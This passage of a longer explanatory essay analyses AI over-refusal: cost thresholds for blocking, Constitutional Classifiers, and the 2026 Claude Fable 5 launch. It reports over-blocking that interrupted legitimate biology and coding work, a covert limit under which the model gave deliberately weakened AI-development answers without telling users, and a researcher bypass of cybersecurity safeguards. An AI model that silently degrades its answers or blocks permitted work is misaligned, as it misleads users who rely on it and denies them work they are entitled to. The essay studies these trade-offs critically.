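Where a model should start refusing is a policy choice. López-Ávila and colleagues describe the line between harmful persuasion and legitimate political information as "a normative deployment choice, not objective ground truth". A civics tutor and a public-sector assistant might use the same model and need different lines. The owner of a robot arm that handles coffee also chooses how many spills to tolerate, but anyone can check whether the coffee spilled. The poor agreement between the audit's judges about harmful answers suggests that no such measurement can show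 that a refusal label was wrong.

Coverage and false refusal have meaning only relative to a stated policy. A model can follow its developer's policy exactly and still score badly on a benchmark based on a more permissive one. A policy also lets developers ask the people who wrote it about any request, however dangerous it would be to answer, whereas SafeOpt has to work outwards from settings already known to be safe.

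Safety training can fail on unfamiliar requests, and people who want harmful answers have a reason to look for such requests, unlike the walls a car's safety filter has to avoid, which are not placed to defeat it. Errors should still be concentrated on unfamiliar inputs, and SaP's complete failure against one unfamiliar kind of attack on Qwen2-1.5B is consistent with this. However, statistical guarantees do not carry over if they assume that future cases come from the same source as past ones. Rejectron is a closer comparison because its guarantee allows for an attacker who chooses the test cases.

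**Better representations.** GOAL reduced both over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests on Gemma, and Qwen2.5-32B made almost no errors of either kind on OR-Bench, so the trade-off between them is not fixed. These results are compatible with the analogy to estimated safe regions, since adding the cup's acceleration also reduced both errors for the coffee arm. With a given representation, moving the boundary still exchanges one error for the other.

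Learned representations weaken the analogy in another way. The coffee arm's engineers measure tilt in degrees, which training does not change. In a language model, training changes the hidden states along with the boundary, and two requests that are far apart in layer 13 can be close together in layer 32. So whether a request lies where examples are sparse depends on which model and layer are used to measure distance. Researchers can avoid some of this problem by changing the requests themselves in controlled steps, as Xue and colleagues did with their rewritten triggers. But no known distance between requests is as reliable as a slope limit derived from physics, and without such a distance, nobody can certify that the requests between two safe examples are safe.

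## What caution costs in deployed AI systems

A company that runs a chatbot for millions of people cannot certify that requests lying between its known safe examples are safe, but its software still has to answer or block each one. How strictly the company should block requests depends on how likely they are to be harmful, and on how much harm comes from answering a harmful request or blocking a harmless one.

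### When blocking costs less than answering

Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, given everything the system can observe. Let *C*ᵣ be the cost of refusing a harmless request and *C*ₘ the cost of missing a harmful one. Answering does damage only if the request is harmful, so its expected cost is *p* × *C*ₘ. Blocking does damage only if the request is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*ᵣ. Blocking is cheaper when *p* × *C*ₘ is larger than (1 − *p*) × *C*ᵣ, or, after rearranging, when

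*p* > *C*ᵣ / (*C*ᵣ + *C*ₘ).

If missing a harmful request is as bad as refusing a harmless one, the software should block requests that are more than 50% likely to be harmful. If a missed harm is 999 times as bad as a wrong refusal, that threshold falls to 1 in 1,000, and the software should block even a request that is 99.8% likely to be harmless. A wide safety margin can therefore be a reasonable choice even with a good classifier.

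Both *C*ᵣ and *C*ₘ depend on the alternatives to the model's answer. If a weaker model answers each blocked request, and its answer is worth 80% as much to the user, *C*ᵣ falls to a fifth of its former value and the threshold drops from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 5,000. A better fallback let the car in the earlier example drive closer to the wall, but here it justifies blocking more requests, because each wrong refusal does less damage. *C*ₘ should include only the harm that the answer adds, which is small if an attacker could get the same information from a search engine.

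The rule depends on numbers that nobody knows well for rare catastrophes. If one expert judges a missed harm to be 1,000 times as bad as a wrong refusal and another judges it to be a million times as bad, their thresholds also differ by a factor of about 1,000, so they could disagree about most of the doubtful requests even if they agreed completely about the data.

### A million requests, 100 of them harmful

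Harmful requests are rare, so even a small false refusal rate can produce far more wrong refusals than correct ones. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful, and a classifier blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 0.4% of the harmless ones. It blocks 99 harmful requests and about 4,000 harmless ones.

| | Wrongly blocks 0.4% | Wrongly blocks 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 99 | 99 |
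| Harmless requests blocked | About 4,000 | About 500 |
| Harmless requests blocked for each harmful one stopped | 40 | 5 |
| Share of blocked requests that were harmful | 2.4% | 17% |

Overall accuracy is again a poor guide, because software that blocked nothing would be right 99.99% of the time, compared with 99.6% for the classifier in the first column. By the cost rule, the classifier is worth using if a missed harm is more than about 40 times as bad as a wrong refusal.

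That average can hide a poor tradeoff at the edge of the region. Suppose a looser threshold would have stopped 95 harmful requests and blocked 1,000 harmless ones. The stricter threshold stops 4 more harmful requests but blocks 3,000 more harmless ones, or 750 for each additional harmful request stopped. It is worth choosing only if missing a harmful request is at least 750 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, even though a ratio of only 40 is enough to justify the classifier as a whole.

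Wrong refusals also affect some users more than others. If 10,000 of the million requests are about biology and all 4,000 wrong refusals are among them, the overall rate is still 0.4%, but the software refuses about 40% of harmless biology requests.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published refusal rates for two generations of a classifier that guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first. Its *constitution* is a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. For example, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry but block help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes thousands of example requests and answers for each side, other programs translate and paraphrase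 them, and the team trains the classifiers on the results. Sharma and colleagues found that listing permitted topics as well as forbidden ones was essential to limiting over-refusal. This fits the earlier evidence that models over-refuse when their training data lack harmless examples near the boundary.

One classifier reads the user's request. Another reads the answer as the model writes it, estimates after every token how likely the finished answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. On automated tests, the guarded model refused over 95% of attempts to get around its safety training, compared with 14% without the classifiers. On real traffic, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, close to the 0.4% in the example.

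In the paper's best-known result, people spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype without finding a method that worked on nearly every forbidden question. That prototype refused far more than the later version with the 0.38% figure, so the two results don't show that one system was both that robust and that permissive.

The successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), evaluates each answer together with the request, because an answer that looks harmless alone may be harmful in context. This made the classifier more robust but increased the compute it needed by half. The team offset the increase with a *cascade*, in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute.

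In one version of the cascade, the first classifier used a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If checking an exchange with the first classifier takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade uses 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units on average, compared with 3 for running the second classifier every time. The cascade also helps with false refusals, because when the first classifier is overcautious, its alarms lead to a second check instead of a refusal.

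In the final version, the first stage is a *linear probe*, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's hidden state. Its boundary is flat, like a single facet of the Safety Polytope, and it takes almost no extra compute because the model has already computed the hidden state. During training, the team averaged the probe's scores over several neighbouring tokens so that one alarming word would not flag a whole answer. For example, if seven tokens score −2 and one scores 5, the average is about −1.1, which still counts as harmless.

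| | First generation (2025) | Second generation (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals on real traffic | 0.38% (added) | 0.05% |
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts by testers | 0.019 | 0.005 |

Anthropic describes the new refusal rate as an 87% drop. The rate comes from what Cunningham and colleagues call a shadow deployment. For a month, the classifiers ran on real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and their decisions were recorded without affecting users.

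The evidence for fewer refusals and lower cost is strong. The last row is less certain, because testers found only one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. By the formula for a single failure, 4.7/*n*, the true rate could be as high as 0.024 per 1,000, which is above the first generation's measured rate. But the two intermediate versions also did better than the first generation, so an improvement is likely. Nothing suggests that the team weakened protection to reduce refusals.

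### Why Claude Fable 5 launched with almost all biology blocked

The second-generation classifiers covered a narrow set of topics. In June 2026, Anthropic decided that a narrow set was no longer enough.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has additional classifiers. When these detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. According to the launch post, this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. The blocked topics included most of biology and chemistry.

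Anthropic wrote in a later post, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), that it had intentionally blocked almost all biology queries, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. It gave several reasons. Its tests indicated that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they could not find elsewhere, so a missed request might be catastrophic. Dangerous and beneficial research also often look alike (for example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against), and skilled attackers know how to exploit the resemblance. Finally, building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

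Anthropic gave its cybersecurity classifiers a much larger safety margin than in any earlier launch, though it did not aim to block everything. Another reason for the margin, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), is that it limits the damage when someone gets around the classifier.

Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 and blocks everything above 40, although only requests above 70 are harmful. An attacker finds a wording that lowers every score by 20. A request that would have scored 55 now scores 35 and is answered, but it is harmless. A harmful request that would have scored 80 now scores 60 and is still blocked. The 30-point margin therefore works like the margin of a robust region, though a wording that lowered scores by 50 would defeat it.

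### The complaints

Users soon found that the classifiers blocked ordinary questions. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the over-blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

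Critics also questioned the 5% figure. Heloir Yan, in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, points out that Anthropic counted sessions instead of requests, and argues that a rate acceptable for a chat means something different for a job that runs unattended for eight hours. A rough calculation supports this and shows why an average over all sessions is a poor guide to how often long jobs are interrupted. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of triggering a classifier, a chat with 5 steps has a 0.5% chance of being interrupted, while a job with 500 steps has a 39% chance.

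The angriest criticism concerned a different safeguard. Anthropic had also limited Fable 5's help with advanced AI development, and in this area the model gave deliberately weakened answers without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman reports four main objections:

- Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it appalling to lose access to a research tool in an underhand way.
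- Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies.
- Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would go on using its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else, which would advance the technology and concentrate power at the same time.
- Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, argued that limits on AI work also slow medical research that depends on it.

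Lambert objected to some of the safeguards more than others. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he called the cybersecurity and biology filters quite sensitive and frustrating, but consistent with Anthropic's stated views and within its rights.

A false refusal can do much more harm when it is hidden than when it is visible. A user who sees a refusal can rephrase the question or go elsewhere, but a user who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may rely on it.

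Anthropic apologised within two days and made the limits visible. It explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because attackers can probe it, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false positives (reproduced in Willison, 2026). A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the new classifiers. Making the limits visible therefore probably increased false refusals, at least for a time, though the critics would presumably still prefer it.

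### A stricter cybersecurity classifier

On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way round some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from accessing them. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

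In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a stricter classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not publish how much more often.

According to Anthropic, the technique had reached only into the safety margin, and several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the answers added little to what an attacker could already do, and the cost rule only weakly supports blocking them. But the stricter classifier had another benefit, because Anthropic developed it while working with the government to restore access, and for most users a few more interruptions were surely better than no access. The episode also shows that *C*ₘ for a company can include the political and commercial consequences of a bypass, which may be large even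 when the direct harm is small.

In a post after the model's return, Anthropic set out which cybersecurity requests it meant to block:

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by breaking in | Block until the company can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
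| Benign | Debugging, installing security patches | Allow, apart from errors |

Anthropic does not consider the requests in the third row highly concerning, but it blocks many of them to reduce the number of high-risk requests that get through.

### How the biology rules changed

Anthropic updated the biology classifier on 6 August and explained the change in a post the next day. Over several weeks, it had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could now ask Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results, explain symptoms or teach them biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional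 biology research.

An 85% drop could come from a better classifier, a looser threshold or a narrower definition of what to block. The post attributes the change to a classifier that distinguishes better between harmless and dual-use requests, but it also shows the boundary moving so that more requests get through. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research requests, but didn't give the rates at which such requests were missed before and after the change. Outsiders can therefore see that coverage increased, but not whether false acceptances did too.

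Anthropic's gradual widening of the region resembles SafeOpt's growth from a safe starting point, but Anthropic gets poorer feedback. Each SafeOpt test shows whether the setting was safe. A company rarely finds out what a user did with an answer, though it is better placed than a bank facing selective labels because it can read blocked requests and judge which were harmless. Anthropic's launch post says it keeps Fable traffic for 30 days partly for this purpose.

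### From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September with what Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) calls "adjusted safety interventions". *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of the drop came from a policy change that allowed the model to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write programs that exploit them.

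The announcement also describes the 60% as a reduction in false positives, but the two descriptions are not equivalent. If Anthropic stops blocking a kind of request that it used to block on purpose, interventions fall even if the classifier is no better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. The earlier blocks count as false positives under the new policy but not under the old one.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. It still has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The company's help page, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, lists the current rules for all three Fable versions:

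- Requests for offensive cybersecurity techniques go to Opus 4.8. Fable can help with routine security work, but users should expect high fallback rates.
- A large fraction of dual-use biology requests, including drug design, go to Opus 5. Anthropic does not recommend Fable for professional biology research.
- A narrow set of requests about advanced AI development also go to Opus 5.
- Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning get no answer from any model.

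The classifiers check everything Fable reads, including files and search results, so a document can trigger a fallback even if the user's own message is harmless. After a fallback in Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Developers who use Fable's API have to set up the fallback themselves, and until they do, a blocked request stops.

A false refusal can also cost money. If a biology classifier blocks a request before the model has written anything, Anthropic still charges for it, to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It does not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage. The company says the categories it charges for had the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026.

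### Whether the wide margin was justified

Anthropic's case for blocking a topic is strongest when the alternative is delaying the model. In June 2026, a biologist whose question went to Opus 4.8 got the same answer she would have got if Fable 5 had been delayed, while programmers and writers got a better model weeks earlier. Compared with a delay, the broad biology block made few people worse off, apart from the annoyance and interrupted work.

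The critics' case is stronger when the alternative is a more precise classifier. Anthropic removed most biology fallbacks within two months by describing harmless uses in detail, which suggests that more work could have prevented much of the early over-blocking. It is hard to judge from outside whether the company could have done that work before June. It had doubled its staff working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch, so it was not neglecting the general problem.

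Howard's and Ball's objections would apply even if the classifiers made no mistakes. They are about who decides which uses are acceptable and whether the company that decides also benefits. The cost rule cannot answer these questions because both costs are inputs to it, and a company that competes with the people it refuses has a reason to set *C*ᵣ too low.

### Verified access

Changing a threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. *Verified access* gives the system more information by letting people show who they are and what they are authorised to do. As Anthropic notes about high-risk cybersecurity work, legitimate and harmful requests often differ in their context, which the text of the request does not contain.

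In the earlier example, 20 of the 10,000 people who ask the same question about a medicine intend to poison someone, so the probability of harm is 0.2%. If a missed harm is 999 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the threshold for refusal is 0.1%, and the system should refuse everyone. If 3,000 of these people can prove that they work in health care, and only one of those 3,000 intends harm, the probability for that group is 0.03%, which is below the threshold. For the other 7,000 it is 0.27%, which is above it.

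| Policy | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered | Total cost (one wrong refusal = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 0 | 20 | 19,980 |
| Refuse everyone | 9,980 | 0 | 9,980 |
| Answer only verified users | 6,981 | 1 | 7,980 |

The threshold is the same in the last two rows, but verification lowers the total cost by splitting one intermediate-risk group into two groups with different risks. It still lets one poisoner through, and it doesn't help the 6,981 people who have good reasons for asking but no credentials, such as carers and students.

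Anthropic runs two programs of this kind, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Each gives approved organisations access to Mythos with more permissive safeguards in their own field. A biologist in the life sciences program is still subject to the cybersecurity safeguards. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only a set of US organisations could use it, and the life sciences program had just enrolled its first participants. By the release of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had expanded both programs.

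A strict verification check excludes small laboratories and independent researchers, while a lax one admits impostors. An attacker who steals a verified account can also do everything its owner could. The benefit of verification therefore depends on how well credentials predict intentions. If verified users were as likely to mean harm as everyone else, checking their credentials would add work without improving safety.

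### Blocked access and lost ability

A safeguarded model can perform worse because a classifier keeps users from an ability the model still has, or because safety training has weakened the ability itself. Engineers can reverse the first problem by changing the classifier, but reversing the second would require more training.

Fable and Mythos are the same model, so comparing them shows the effect of blocked access unusually clearly. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Anthropic reports 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) attributes the 5.1-point gap to the cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks have nothing to do with cybersecurity. When a safeguard was triggered, Opus 4.8 finished the task, sometimes successfully. Apart from random variation between runs, the safeguards must therefore have affected at least 5.1%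 of attempts, and probably more.

The effect on a score also depends on the fallback. Ministral-8B's exam score collapsed with refusal but not with steering. In Anthropic's tests of computer use, any task on which a safeguard intervened scored zero, so a false alarm lowered the score more there than on Terminal-Bench. paddo adds that many users believed Fable 5 had become less intelligent when it returned in July. He says the model had not changed, and the classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

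Comparing Fable with Mythos cannot reveal any ability that both lost in training, so to find such losses researchers have to compare a model before and after safety training. Tiansheng Huang and colleagues did this in 2025 with open *reasoning models*, which write out their working at length before they answer. The team trained the models further on harmful requests paired with safe responses. The models became safer but less accurate on mathematics and science questions, a loss the team called the *safety tax*. The loss was larger when the training responses were immediate refusals than when they began with reasoning about the request.

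The size of the safety tax therefore depends on the training data, much as over-refusal depended on the wording of refusals in Kim and Kim's experiment. It may also depend on the order of training. Huang and colleagues added safety training after the models had learned to reason, and training for safety and reasoning together might reduce the tax. GOAL trained ordinary language models on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests and hardly changed their general ability.

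A model can score lower on a test without having lost an ability, even after researchers have changed its weights. For example, one of Xue and colleagues' models refused nearly all the school mathematics problems it was tested on. Ordinary scoring would count those refusals as wrong answers, although the model might have solved many of the problems if it had tried. To measure a safety tax, researchers need to count refusals separately and compare accuracy on the questions the model attempts both before and after training.
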